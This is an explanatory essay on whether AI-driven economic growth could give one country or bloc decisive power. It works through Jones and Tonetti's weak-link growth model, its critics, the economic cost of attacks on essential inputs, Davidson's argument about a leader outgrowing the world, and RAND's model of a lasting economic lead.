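How much the United States could slow AI development without losing its race with China depends on the size of its lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* divides the race into computing power, models and applications, and estimates that the United States has about ten times China's computing power. With a lead that large, safety rules that slightly slowed American development would be unlikely to lose the race. Cowen would probably answer that China's energy supply and its ability to copy American models make the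 lead smaller than it looks.

Cowen's own theory of growth suggests that applications matter most. He blames slow adoption on institutions, and his examples are American. When Finer said that China seemed to be far ahead in using AI in industry, Cowen said that whether a country could lead in models and still lose overall was "a key question". If Chinese institutions were quicker to adopt AI, and AI raised China's annual growth by one percentage point more than America's, China's economy would grow by about a third relative to America's over thirty years.

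## The weak-link model: why very capable AI may raise output slowly

Cowen blames slow institutions for the modest growth he expects from AI. Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, also forecast modest growth for the next few decades, even though firms in their model adopt a machine as soon as it becomes cheaper than a worker. They do not think AI is weak. Jones said in May 2026 that he expects AI to change the world between 2015 and 2045 much more than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

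The weak-link explanation is that producing almost anything takes many different steps, and being extremely good at some of them does not make up for being ordinary at the rest. Jones calls the steps that hold back the whole "weak links". One of his examples is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 because a rubber seal failed. He also points out that a desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as its 1970s equivalent, but researchers are not 100 million times as productive, because somebody still has to decide what to compute. Aghion, Jones and Jones similarly suggested in an earlier paper on AI that growth may depend on what is essential and hard to improve.

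Jobs have weak links too. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more, because reading scans is only part of their job. Jones expects Uber drivers to fare worse, since driving is nearly their whole job.

### How the model works

1. The economy makes its output from a large number of tasks, all of them essential. A number called the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), measures how easily one task replaces another. Jones and Tonetti set it at 0.3. If one task becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to another, firms then use only about 3 percent more of it relative to the other.
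2. Either a machine or a person can do each task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper.
3. Machines get better at their tasks faster than people get better at theirs.
4. Firms therefore hand over more tasks to machines as time passes. On average they start with the tasks where labour costs most.
5. Research works the same way as the rest of the economy, so automation also speeds up the discovery of new ideas, and new ideas improve the machines.

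The model's results depend most on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If σ is below 1, people spend a smaller share of their money on whatever gets cheap, and the scarce tasks limit output. Computers seem to fit this pattern. Their share of American business income rose from about 3.7 percent to 4.3 percent during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0 percent, even though computing power kept growing enormously.

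Jones and Tonetti also rely on published estimates of how easily machines replace workers across the economy, which mostly lie between 0.3 and 0.7. They treat these as upper limits for σ, because the estimates include the possibility of automating new tasks and σ does not. This supports a value below 1 but is weaker evidence for exactly 0.3, and the choice between 0.3 and 0.7 makes a very large difference to the model's results.

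### How much past growth came from automation

The first half of the paper looks back to 1950. Jones and Tonetti divide growth in total factor productivity into two parts:

productivity growth = baseline + (capital's share of income × the gap between machine and human improvement)

The baseline covers people's improvement at their tasks, plus any other source of productivity growth. For American private business from 1950 to 2023, the equation is roughly 1.2 = −0.1 + (0.35 × 3.6). Nearly all of the growth came from machines, which improved about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did.

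A firm switches a task from a worker to a machine when the two cost the same, so the switch adds nothing at first. The gain comes in later years, because the machine keeps improving and the worker would not have.

The two economists then ask what would have happened if firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, while existing machines improved as fast as they actually did. At least 87 percent of productivity growth would have disappeared. The machines would have become so cheap that their share of income fell almost to zero, and further improvements in them would hardly have mattered.

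These estimates depend on how many tasks firms had automated in each year, which no statistical agency records. Jones and Tonetti therefore had ChatGPT list essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one, decade by decade. By this method, machines did about a third of tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023.

The method makes the historical result fragile. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT estimated, the lower limit on the gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. The share of growth that depended on new automation also falls, to 57 percent, if σ is 0.1. Jones and Tonetti's January draft described the use of ChatGPT as the weak link in their results.

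The numbers have also moved between drafts. The March draft is still marked as preliminary.

| | January 2026 draft | March 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improve than people, per year | At least 5 points | 3.6 points in private business |
| Share of productivity growth since 1950 that needed new automation | Essentially all | At least 87 percent |
| Output in 2060, compared with steady growth | 19 percent higher | 13 percent higher |

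*Past Automation and Future AI*, Balsinde's summary of a February talk, attributes around half of past growth to automation. The finding that automation raised growth has held up better than the estimate of how much.

### What an unlimited supply is worth

The model gives a simple formula for how much richer the economy would be if AI could do one kind of work in unlimited amounts at no cost.

Call that work's present share of income *s*. Suppose its supply becomes *x* times as large and everything else stays the same. Output is then multiplied by

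((1 − *s*) + *s* × *x*^(−(1 − σ)/σ))^(−σ/(1 − σ))

The share *s* appears because, in a competitive market, what firms pay for an input reflects what a little more of it would add to output. When σ is below 1, the power of *x* is negative, so the term containing *x* shrinks towards zero as supply grows. With an unlimited supply it vanishes, and output is multiplied by

(1 − *s*)^(−σ/(1 − σ))

The gain is finite, however good the AI is. Software accounts for about 2 percent of American output, so *s* is 0.02. If σ is 0.5, output rises by a factor of 1/0.98, or about 2 percent. Jones often says that infinite software would make the country only 2 percent richer. His rule of thumb that the gain equals the share holds for small shares when σ is 0.5. With the paper's own value of 0.3, the gain is below 1 percent.

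| Share of income that AI makes unlimited | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent (software) | 0.5 percent | 0.9 percent | 2 percent | 6 percent |
| One third | 11 percent | 19 percent | 50 percent | 238 percent |
| One half | 19 percent | 35 percent | 100 percent | 700 percent |

The bottom left figure matches Jones's 19 percent for AI that replaces all cognitive labour. Conversable Economist does not give Jones's σ, but 0.2 produces 18.9 percent, and the blog Bayesian Investor attributes that value to the model in a post on Jones's recent work. Spread over ten years, the gain adds about 1.8 percentage points a year to growth, for that decade only.

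The March draft instead gives cognitive work a third of income and reports a gain of 18 percent, though its formula comes closer to 19. An earlier version, quoted in MBI Deep Dives' *The Slow Singularity*, made the same assumptions about AI but used σ = 0.5 and got 50 percent. A gain of 50 percent over two decades would add 2 percentage points a year to American growth, roughly doubling it while the gain lasted. Concluding from the 18 percent figure that AI barely matters for growth therefore relies heavily on the value of σ.

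The calculation also holds the supply of every other task fixed, so the accountants and programmers whom AI replaces produce nothing afterwards. If cognitive work is half of all labour, and everyone who did it moves to the remaining human tasks and does them as well as the people already there, the gain with σ at 0.3 rises from 19 percent to about 48 percent. Not every accountant would make a good electrician, so the true figure is probably between the two, and in either case the gain happens only once.

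### Two simulated futures

To study growth over time, Jones and Tonetti let automation continue and include research in the model. Output pays for research, research produces ideas, ideas improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks and raise output. They call this loop a flywheel. The tasks that machines cannot yet do slow it, as does the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

In one of two simulated versions of the model, AI continues the pattern of automation since 1950. Growth in income per person starts at 2 percent a year and rises only to 2.5 percent by 2075. In 2060, people are 13 percent richer than they would have been with steady growth.

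In the other version, AI breaks with past trends, and machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and gets close to 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite around 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, so the model must stop being useful before that date. In a newer version of this path, from Jones's May slides, growth reaches 13 percent by 2040.

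Jones and Tonetti consider the two versions extremes and expect a mixture. The range between them is very wide, since one path looks like the twentieth century for another fifty years and the other is explosive within about thirty. The fast path takes about forty years to reach its explosion even though machines in every industry improve at the pace of computers.

### What would make growth last

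To keep growth high, firms would have to go on automating tasks until almost none needed people. Jones and Tonetti distinguish three ways this could end:

- Machines eventually do everything. Output then depends only on machines, which can build more machines, and growth explodes.
- A few essential tasks always need people. Suppose these are 5 percent of the total and AI does the other 95 percent without limit. With σ at 0.3, output is about 3.6 times as high as before, and then growth slows to the rate at which people improve at the last few tasks. The model puts that at 0.5 percent a year, a figure its authors chose by introspection.
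- The share of human tasks keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. What happens then depends on how strongly growth feeds on itself.

In the slow simulation, the three paths look the same for about 75 years, so people could infer little from growth in 2050 about which path they were on.

For the last case, Jones and Tonetti calculate Φ (phi), which is roughly the percentage by which output per person eventually rises, through extra research, when total output rises by 1 percent. If Φ is above 1, each round of growth causes a larger one and growth accelerates without limit, while below 1 the growth rate levels off. They get 0.95 when AI follows past patterns and 2.06 when it breaks with them. A value of 0.95 implies growth that slowly approaches 19 percent a year, which is still very high.

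The Φ of 0.95 is too close to 1 to settle whether growth would explode. It relies on a long-run capital share of 36 percent, which the March draft says follows from its chosen parameters. Those parameters actually give 41 percent, which raises Φ to about 1.13, so growth would explode. In the January draft, Φ was above 1, but output was still only 19 percent above trend in 2060. The forecast of slow growth for the next few decades therefore holds whether Φ is above or below 1. But this work does not show that AI can never cause explosive growth.

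Even full automation might run into other limits. The model contains only labour and capital, and Conversable Economist points out that AI cannot create more land or natural resources. If energy or minerals could not keep up, they would become the next weak links.

### Critics who expect faster automation

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, accepts the historical accounting but thinks the forecast contains little that is specific to AI. A growth economist of ten years ago would have recognised all the parts. He suggests several changes:

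- In the model, new ideas improve every task at once. In reality, companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks, because that is where the money is.
- The model has a single stock of ideas, so it cannot represent AI that improves AI.
- AI may make research itself more productive, by helping scientists to combine earlier work and choose better experiments. The model assumes that research will get harder at its historical rate.
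- An economy could build up a stock of digital workers through investment, much as it builds factories, instead of waiting for human workers to improve.
- Machines may help people to do the bottleneck tasks better, as well as replacing them at other tasks.

The objection about directed research is the most damaging because Jones himself states its premise. He says weak links are scarce and therefore earn high returns, which gives companies a reason to work on them. But high returns cannot remove every bottleneck. Drug companies already have strong reasons to want faster clinical trials, yet trials are still slow.

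Coey's point about research matters less for the next few decades than it might appear to. The model has a parameter for how much existing ideas help or hinder the search for new ones, and the paper sets it at −2, meaning they hinder it a lot. If AI raised this to −1, Φ in the slow version would rise from 0.95 to about 1.4 and growth would eventually explode. But starting from 2 percent growth, the explosion would be about 120 years away by the paper's rough formula. A much earlier explosion would need firms to automate tasks much faster from the start.

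Bayesian Investor disputes this. He expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, and robots that can do general physical work as well as a typical person by about the end of this decade. In his view, σ stops mattering once the weak links no longer involve human labour. He adds that the historical data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from general-purpose AI.

Jones and Tonetti think people will probably keep doing some tasks for several more decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate business deal and playing professional sport. Bayesian Investor expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks the economy needs to grow. He cites measurements by the research organisation METR that show AI completing longer and longer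 tasks, and claims that the trend will extend to physical work.

METR's tasks are mostly software, so they are good evidence about AI's ability to do programming but weak evidence about its ability to do physical work such as an electrician's. Jones uses self-driving cars to warn that automating physical tasks can be slow. A car completed the US Defense Department's desert race without a driver in 2005, but more than twenty years later driverless taxis still serve only some cities. Even once a robot can rewire a house, factories would have to build millions of them before they noticeably raised GDP.

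This disagreement is mostly about timing, because the model would also produce very fast growth if robots could soon do everything. The period in which AI could shift power while growth stayed low would be short if Bayesian Investor is right, and half a century on the slow path.

### What it costs to break a link

The formula for a change in supply also quantifies Jones's warning that weak links slow AI's benefits but may speed up its risks.

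In the software example, with *s* at 0.02 and σ at 0.5, output is multiplied by 1/(0.98 + 0.02/*x*), where *x* is the amount of software available as a multiple of the normal amount. An unlimited supply raises output by about 2 percent. If an attack destroys 99 percent of the software, *x* is 0.01, the second term in the denominator becomes 2, and output falls to 1/2.98 of its normal level, a cut of about 66 percent.

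| Change in an input worth 2 percent of income | Change in output, σ = 0.5 | Change in output, σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited supply | +2.0 percent | +0.5 percent |
| Supply doubles | +1.0 percent | +0.5 percent |
| 10 percent lost | −0.2 percent | −0.3 percent |
| Half lost | −2.0 percent | −6 percent |
| 90 percent lost | −15 percent | −73 percent |
| 99 percent lost | −66 percent | −97 percent |

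Lowering σ shrinks the gains from AI and enlarges the losses from attacks. So if AI adds little to growth because tasks are poor substitutes for one another, the same poor substitutability makes attacks on those tasks more harmful. This may explain why AI would strengthen a state's ability to hurt its rivals while barely changing its own economy.

But limited damage to an input reduces output only slightly. Losing a tenth of an input that earns 2 percent of income lowers output by roughly 0.2 or 0.3 percent. An attacker would have to take out most of the input to cause severe losses. Software also runs on billions of separate devices, so it isn't really a single input that someone could switch off. A flaw in one banking system, for example, does not disable a water pump.

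Jones mainly worries about what he calls bad actors. Besides the financial system, he mentions a virology lab as a target. An unofficial write-up of his talk, survival8's *AI And Our Economic Future* (2026), adds the electric grid. He does not argue that governments could use the same weakness to coerce each other.

### Could a state use this to coerce another?

Suppose one country's AI could shut down a rival's payment system or power grid, and the rival had no equivalent capability. The first country threatens a shutdown unless the rival withdraws from a disputed island. If the rival gives way, the first country has power in Dahl's sense, even if neither economy has grown any faster. If growth then followed Jones and Tonetti's slow path, it would stay close to 2 percent for decades after the balance of power had shifted. In this case AI would decide power without sustaining high growth,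 provided the threat works.

A 66 percent cut in output that lasts a week lowers that year's output by about 1.3 percent, and a three-day cut lowers it by about half a percent. Governments have accepted much larger losses rather than give up territory. When Russian hackers cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers in December 2015, engineers restored it within hours by operating the switches by hand. Physical damage lasts longer, because a large transformer can take a year or more to replace. An attacker would therefore want software that wrecks equipment, which is harder to make than software that turns it off.

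**Stockpiles and substitutes.** The model's σ describes how an economy adjusts over years and is a poor guide to a crisis. In the first days, firms may have no substitute, but they can use up stocks. After a few months they find other methods. In the spring of 2024, Russian missiles and drones destroyed about 9 gigawatts of Ukraine's generating capacity, roughly half of what the country had used at the previous winter's peak. Ukraine imported electricity and ran generators. Its output still grew by about 3 percent that year, and it did not surrender.

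The Arab oil embargo of 1973 is a better example of a broken link that changed what other governments did. Arab producers cut output and stopped selling to the United States, and the price of oil roughly quadrupled within a few months. The European Community and Japan soon issued statements more favourable to the Arab side, but Israel did not give up the territory it had taken in 1967. The embargo ended in March 1974, having given the producers some influence over the public positions of Europe and Japan but much less over Israel's military position. The importing countries then formed the International Energy Agency, whose members must hold oil stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports, so a similar threat would now achieve less.

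AI that finds software flaws can help people fix them as well as exploit them. Attackers have an advantage because one unrepaired flaw may be enough, and repairs are slow in hospitals and power stations that run on old equipment. Defenders can keep the most important systems off the internet, hold spare parts and practise running things by hand. None of this is very expensive compared with the possible losses. Jones thinks spending $100 billion a year on AI safety in general, about a third of one percent of American output, would be easy to justify.

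A threat also has to be believable without revealing how to defeat it. If the attacker demonstrates a cyberweapon, the target learns which flaw to repair, but without a demonstration, the target may assume the attacker is bluffing. Capable AI could ease this problem, because a state that kept finding new flaws could reveal one and still have others to use.

The leading country has weak links too, and a richer, more computerised economy may have more to lose from an attack on them. A nuclear-armed rival could also respond to the collapse of its power grid with military force, possibly including nuclear weapons. The threat of such an attack is most useful against a state that can neither retaliate nor count on a powerful ally, which excludes China and the United States. Those two would more likely be able to do each other serious harm without either getting its way.

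The ability would also have to remain limited to a few actors. Jones says that people have managed nuclear weapons so far because they are rare, and he asks what would happen if everybody had one. If a dozen governments and some criminal gangs could break the same links a year after the leader could, the world would be more dangerous, but the leader would have little ability to threaten others.

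## Could the leading country outgrow the rest of the world?

In the weak-link model, AI could help one state threaten another while both economies grew slowly. Tom Davidson considered a route to power through economic growth alone. In an August 2025 essay for Forethought, he asked whether the country leading in AI could grow until it produced nearly all of the world's output. It would then have a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. He left military force out of the analysis and called the essay speculative.

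Davidson's argument works only if growth is superexponential, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising, and if larger economies grow faster because they are larger. Neither is true of rich countries today, and Davidson notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

### Why growth might keep speeding up

An economy today can use its output to build more machines but not to create more workers, and extra machines without extra workers soon add little. Davidson considers AI that automates physical as well as cognitive work, which would remove this limit. The economy would spend its output on AI workers and robots, which would produce more output to spend on more of them.

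Something similar happened in the past. Davidson (2021) pointed out in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that world growth sped up greatly over the last 10,000 years. For most of that time, more food meant more people, and more people had more ideas about how to produce food. This feedback loop ended when richer families began having fewer children.

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the case for explosive growth in *Explosive growth from AI automation*. Their main argument concerns returns to scale. Suppose machines do all the work, and write output as

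*Y* = *A* × *K*^β

where *K* is the stock of machines, including AI workers, and *A* is their productivity. If β (beta) is 1, twice as many machines make twice as much. But the extra output also pays for more research, which raises *A*. From earlier estimates of how quickly ideas get harder to find, Erdil and Besiroglu infer that doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by about 25 percent. Doubling both machines and research therefore multiplies output by about 2.5, which more than pays for the next doubling, so each doubling comes sooner than the last. Growth accelerates whenever β is above 0.68.

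They also argue that growth could be explosive without any new ideas if AI workers were cheap enough. Using 2023 hardware prices and a middling estimate of the human brain's computing power, they put the cost of an AI worker at about $15,000. An economy that invested a fifth of its output could then grow by more than 30 percent a year. If the brain does ten times as much computing, which is also credible, the worker costs $150,000 and the economy would have to invest everything it produced. Hardware prices were halving about every two and a half years, and at that rate the $150,000 worker would cost roughly $9,000 after a decade. The calculation leaves out the cost of robot bodies.

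Their remaining argument requires only a one-time gain in output. If AI cheaply automated 90 percent of tasks and the elasticity of substitution were 0.5, output could rise a hundredfold. Jones and Tonetti's formula, which assumes displaced workers stay idle, gives a tenfold gain with the same numbers. A hundredfold gain means growth of 58 percent a year if it is spread over ten years, but less than 10 percent a year over fifty.

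### How strong the case is

Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections and rated five "unlikely" and four "very unlikely" to block explosive growth. They still put the odds of explosive growth no higher than about even, because the chances of several unlikely obstacles add up and because the models are untested in such conditions. They consider odds below 20 percent unreasonably low.

One objection is that people may prefer to get some services from other people, which would hold GDP down however good the machines were. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that military strength, energy use and chip production could still grow explosively. If so, a country could gain power through physical growth that mostly did not show up in GDP.

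The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) is much more sceptical. It compares the models to an economist's joke about opening a tin by assuming a can-opener, since they let accumulation pay for more accumulation forever. It makes three main criticisms:

- Research gets harder. According to the study that supplied Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate, the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years just to keep income growing steadily. The 25 percent gain from doubling research might therefore shrink towards nothing.
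- Increasing returns in one business may not apply to the whole economy. A pizzeria may get more efficient as it grows, but eventually people get tired of pizza and want hamburgers, and ideas about pizza don't help much with those.
- Somebody has to buy the output. If the owners of machines spent all their income on more machines, production would outrun consumption and profits would collapse.

The point about consumers is the least convincing, because a government that wanted power could buy the robots and weapons itself. China has invested about 40 percent of its output for two decades even though consumer spending lagged.

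The point about research is more serious for Davidson. If new ideas stopped raising productivity and β were 1, an economy of AI workers could still grow very fast, but at a steady rate that did not depend on its size. A large country and a small one that invested the same share of output would grow equally fast. If one country started growing at 30 percent two years before its rival, while the rival still grew at 2 percent, its economy would become about 60 percent larger relative to the rival's. The ratio would then stay constant once the rival also grew at 30 percent. To outgrow the world, a country would therefore need growth that kept accelerating as its economy got larger, not just explosive growth.

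*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes an "industrial explosion" in which robots build more robots, factories and power plants. It estimates that a $100,000 robot working nearly around the clock could replace about $250,000 of wages a year and pay for itself within six months. Output could then double every few years or even months. But the estimate uses today's wages, and the returns would fall as robots became common. It also assumes that robots can do skilled work, although the paper compares the dexterity of current general-purpose robots to that of a very drunk person.

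### The equation

Davidson illustrates the argument with an equation in which an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size:

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *k* × *Y*₀ × *t*)

Here *Y*₀ is output at the start, *t* is time in years, and the economy's yearly growth rate at any moment is *k* times its current output. Suppose *k* is 0.01, the leader starts with an output of 2 and the follower with 1, and they neither trade with nor copy each other.

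| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's growth rate | Follower's growth rate | Leader divided by follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 percent | 1 percent | 2 |
| 25 | 4 | 1.33 | 4 percent | 1.3 percent | 3 |
| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 10 percent | 1.7 percent | 6 |
| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | 100 percent | 2.0 percent | 51 |

The equation predicts that the leader's output becomes infinite in year 50, so it must fail before then. Until it fails, the follower moves along the same path as the leader, fifty years behind. The ratio of the leader's output to the follower's keeps rising, because fifty years of growth multiplies output by an ever larger factor.

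The leader's advantage rises from 2 to 3 while it grows at no more than 4 percent a year, a rate rich countries have managed before, so a moderate shift in relative output needs only ordinary growth. The leader reaches near-total dominance, with 98 percent of the combined output, only when it is growing at 100 percent a year.

The equation also gives a simple rule:

ratio now = 1 + (ratio at the start − 1) × (leader's growth now / leader's growth at the start)

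The leader's percentage lead over the follower thus rises in proportion to the leader's growth rate. A narrow lead therefore becomes dominance only at very high growth rates. A bloc that started with 55 percent of world output and 3 percent annual growth would reach a 60 percent share when it was growing at 6.75 percent a year, and a 90 percent share only when its growth passed 100 percent a year.

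In Davidson's example, the leader starts 50 percent larger than its rival, a lead equal to 14 years of growth at 3 percent. If output eventually doubles every two years, a 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, making the leader 128 times as large as its rival.

### Trade and self-sufficiency

The equation treats each country as a closed economy, but countries trade, so Davidson thinks the relevant unit is the trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and the other countries would outgrow it if they traded with one another. A country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

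He thinks the United States might pass half of world output through its lead in AI, partly because he overestimates Britain's rise. He also says America and its allies already have more than half. His figures are 25 percent for the United States, 15 for the European Union, 4 for Japan, 3 for Britain, 2 for Canada and 1.5 for Australia, a total of 50.5. South Korea and Taiwan would add a little. But the bloc would lose its majority if a few members left, and its share is well under half after adjusting for lower prices in poorer countries. By the rule above, a bloc that started with 50.5 percent of world output and 3 percent growth would not reach two thirds until it was growing at about 150 percent a year.

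Davidson next considers the objection that no country is self-sufficient, with advanced chips as the main example. He supposes that a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third. Each country's share of world output would stay the same, so a leader with more than half would still be on course to outgrow the rest. Because the leader could credibly threaten to stop trading, it might be able to negotiate a deal that kept trade going and preserved its lead. It could also withdraw from trade gradually.

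Whether a government would accept such a loss depends on how fast it expects to grow. An economy that doubles every year recovers from a two-thirds cut in about 19 months, while one growing at 3 percent a year needs 37 years. The break might also hurt the leader more than the others, and Davidson's conclusion here depends on that not happening. If the leader had 55 percent of world output and its output fell to a third of its previous level, while everyone else's fell only to two thirds, its share would drop to 38 percent.

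### Blocking diffusion, and what it costs

Davidson is least sure about how quickly technology would spread from the leader to other countries. A leader has to discover new technology, while followers can copy it, which is partly how Japan and China grew so fast in the twentieth century. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. Rivals can also train on the output of the leader's models and take apart its robots and phones to see how they work.

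From the 1780s to the 1840s, England tried to prevent this kind of copying by banning the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. But Erdil and Besiroglu report that people kept smuggling out machines and blueprints, workers kept leaving illegally, and the government gave up.

Davidson's best argument for expecting diffusion is that most of the world's workers, machines and raw materials are outside the United States. An American company with superhuman AI would have plenty of cognitive work to sell, and that work is worth most when combined with those resources. For example, American AI companies would compete to advise German manufacturers, who would build robots in Germany, and those robots would then build the next generation there. So Davidson expects most manufacturing after AGI to take place outside the United States, even if America has a big lead in AI.

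The American government could forbid such sales, but that would make America poorer because its companies would lose revenue, perhaps to Chinese competitors. Without a ban, the companies would sell, because the price covers the buyer's use of the technology but not what the buyer's country learns from it.

Suppose open trade would let both the leader and its rival grow at 10 percent a year, while a ban would cut the leader's growth to 7 percent and the rival's to 2. After ten years of the ban, the leader would be about 24 percent poorer than it could have been, but its output would have risen by 61 percent relative to its rival's. The leader would be giving up growth to gain power, which a government that only wanted its country to be rich would not do. The rest of the world would lose much more than the leader.

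Davidson can see two groups that might try to outgrow other countries. One is a small faction that has seized power in the leading country and uses obedient AI systems to run its government and economy. The other is an alliance, such as the United States and its partners, that wants to outgrow authoritarian countries. He sees the export controls on AI chips as the beginning of such an effort, and thinks a Chinese-led bloc could do the same. Forcing other democracies into poverty would be harder to justify to American voters.

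The last objection Davidson considers is that outgrowing others would set a dangerous precedent. If 51 of 100 equal parties could band together and leave 49 behind, then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the other 25. Everyone might foresee this and refuse to start. Davidson replies that some groups will take the risk, as coup plotters do, and that AI might help allies make binding promises. He finds it more convincing that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop its regions from splitting off.

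A bloc with more than half of world output could outgrow the rest of the world if it accepted short-term losses, made its own companies cooperate and stopped its technology from spreading.

### Kokotajlo's replies

In a comment on the essay, Kokotajlo said he thought Davidson had overestimated diffusion. He repeated his earlier argument that copying by people would not speed up as much as AI research, so a product would be obsolete before rivals had worked out how to make it. Once AI did the research, few people would know the secrets and be able to leak them. He thought even a small country, such as Israel, could outgrow the world if it had a long enough head start and nobody attacked or blockaded it, though he admitted this scenario was unlikely.

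Davidson answered that the followers would have AI too, either their own or the leader's, and that AI should speed up copying at least as much as inventing. He and Kokotajlo eventually realized that Kokotajlo was picturing a leader with superintelligence facing rivals without it, while Davidson was picturing a leader that sold its AI abroad. Davidson conceded that if the followers' AI were six months behind during an intelligence explosion, copying could well be too slow, but he expected them to catch up once AI research slowed. Building industry might take years after that, which would give the followers time to copy.

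They also disagreed about companies such as ASML. Davidson thought ASML could demand a large share of the profits or wait for a second AI developer to bargain with, because much of its knowledge is in its engineers' heads or on machines that are not connected to the internet. Kokotajlo expected a superintelligence to overcome this by buying the company, hiring away its staff or paying its suppliers more. Davidson thought the strongest argument for Kokotajlo's view was that a leader might sabotage its rivals' AI for years, but that would not be the peaceful route Davidson's essay describes. Kokotajlo said a small leader would eventually have to conquer territory or expand into space before the others caught up.

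The essay also considers whether one company could outgrow the world. If a company had $1 trillion of factories and robots and nine months before its rivals caught up in AI, it would have to double that capital every month to pass the roughly $400 trillion of physical capital in the rest of the world. Davidson estimated that it would double every year just after AGI, which would give the company about $1.7 trillion after nine months. He later decided that faster doubling was more plausible than he had thought, but he would still bet against one company outgrowing the world.

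Economic size would not necessarily bring domination either. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, pointed out to Davidson that nuclear weapons would still protect much poorer rivals. Davidson agreed that this was an oversight. He replied that a country so far ahead would probably find a way to disable a rival's nuclear forces eventually, but called this speculative.

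### Seizing unclaimed resources

Davidson also argues that a country could outgrow the rest of the world even if larger economies do not grow faster, by claiming resources that nobody owns, such as the high seas and especially the energy of the sun. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that collected most of the rest would be far richer than all other countries combined.

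A country with 60 percent of world output might get only 60 percent of these resources, and claiming them would then leave its relative output unchanged. Its share would grow only if the first to arrive could keep the others out, which Davidson leaves as an open question. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states from claiming territory in space, though a country strong enough to occupy the solar system might ignore it.

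Even a share of resources proportional to the leader's output could matter, because it would make a temporary lead permanent. Technology must eventually reach its limits. A leader with 90 percent of world output would then stop growing and the others would catch up, unless it had already taken 90 percent of the resources.

Growth on Earth might reach its limits early. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that humanity could use about 100 times as much built-up land and 1,000 times as much energy as it does now. If land use rose in proportion to output, growth of 30 percent a year would reach the land limit in about 18 years. A country could therefore gain dominance in less than two decades of explosive growth and secure it by taking resources in space, after which growth on Earth might slow. AI would then have decided global power through growth that might be too brief to count as sustained.

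### If growth does not speed up

If growth stays at its present rate, the leader's margin in Davidson's equation never widens, and this route to power closes.

A lead in AI might still give one country a slightly higher growth rate than its rivals. To go from a quarter of world output to half, the United States would have to triple its output relative to the rest of the world's. If AI added half a percentage point a year to American growth and nothing elsewhere, that would take about 225 years. With two extra points it would take 57 years, provided the rest of the world failed to copy the technology in all that time.

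Cowen's forecast and the slow version of Jones and Tonetti's model both rule out this route. AI that automated office work but not factories would rule it out too, because the need for human workers would still limit how fast output could grow. In general, ruling it out requires slow growth in the leading country's physical economy, not just its GDP, since factories, energy and weapons could multiply while lower prices and spending on human services held the GDP figures down.

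## RAND's model of a lasting economic lead

Davidson's route to dominance needs accelerating growth and works only for a country or bloc with more than half of world output. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, RAND economist Tobias Sytsma (2026) asked whether a smaller lead in AI could last for other reasons. For example, using AI might improve the technology, and the income from AI might pay for more of the hardware it runs on.

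Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that reinforces itself until nothing the follower could realistically do would restore the balance in time to matter. The name echoes Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, but the claim is narrower because Sytsma does not argue that the leader could coerce others and leaves open whether an economic lead would become political or military power.

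### Four gaps between two blocs

The model has a leader and a follower, which can be single countries or groups of them. It follows four gaps between them:

- technology, or how much each unit of work produces, whether a person or an AI does it;
- deployment, or how much AI labour the economy uses;
- hardware, meaning the chips, data centres and energy that run the AI;
- capital, meaning all other machines and buildings.

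Together these determine the gap in income per person. Sytsma measures the gaps in natural logarithms, so 0 means the two blocs are equal, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much.

The leader starts with an advantage in technology, deployment and hardware that lasts between 3 and 24 months and then fades. After that, the gaps change only because of each other:

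change in technology gap = λx × technology gap + β × deployment gap

change in deployment gap = λz × deployment gap + ρ × technology gap − τ × hardware shortfall

change in hardware gap = λh × hardware gap + μ × income gap

The hardware shortfall is the amount by which the deployment gap exceeds the hardware gap. When there is a shortfall, the leader learns only from the AI that its hardware can run, so the hardware gap replaces the deployment gap in the first equation.

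| Parameter | What it measures | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| λx | What a technology lead does by itself. If negative, it fades as rivals copy; if positive, it grows, as in an intelligence explosion | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | How fast a deployment lead fades | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | How fast a hardware lead fades | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much using AI improves it | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better AI increases its use | 0 to 1 |
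| μ | How much extra income goes into hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| τ | How strongly a hardware shortfall holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |

A λx of −0.14, for example, means that a technology lead halves in about five years if nothing sustains it.

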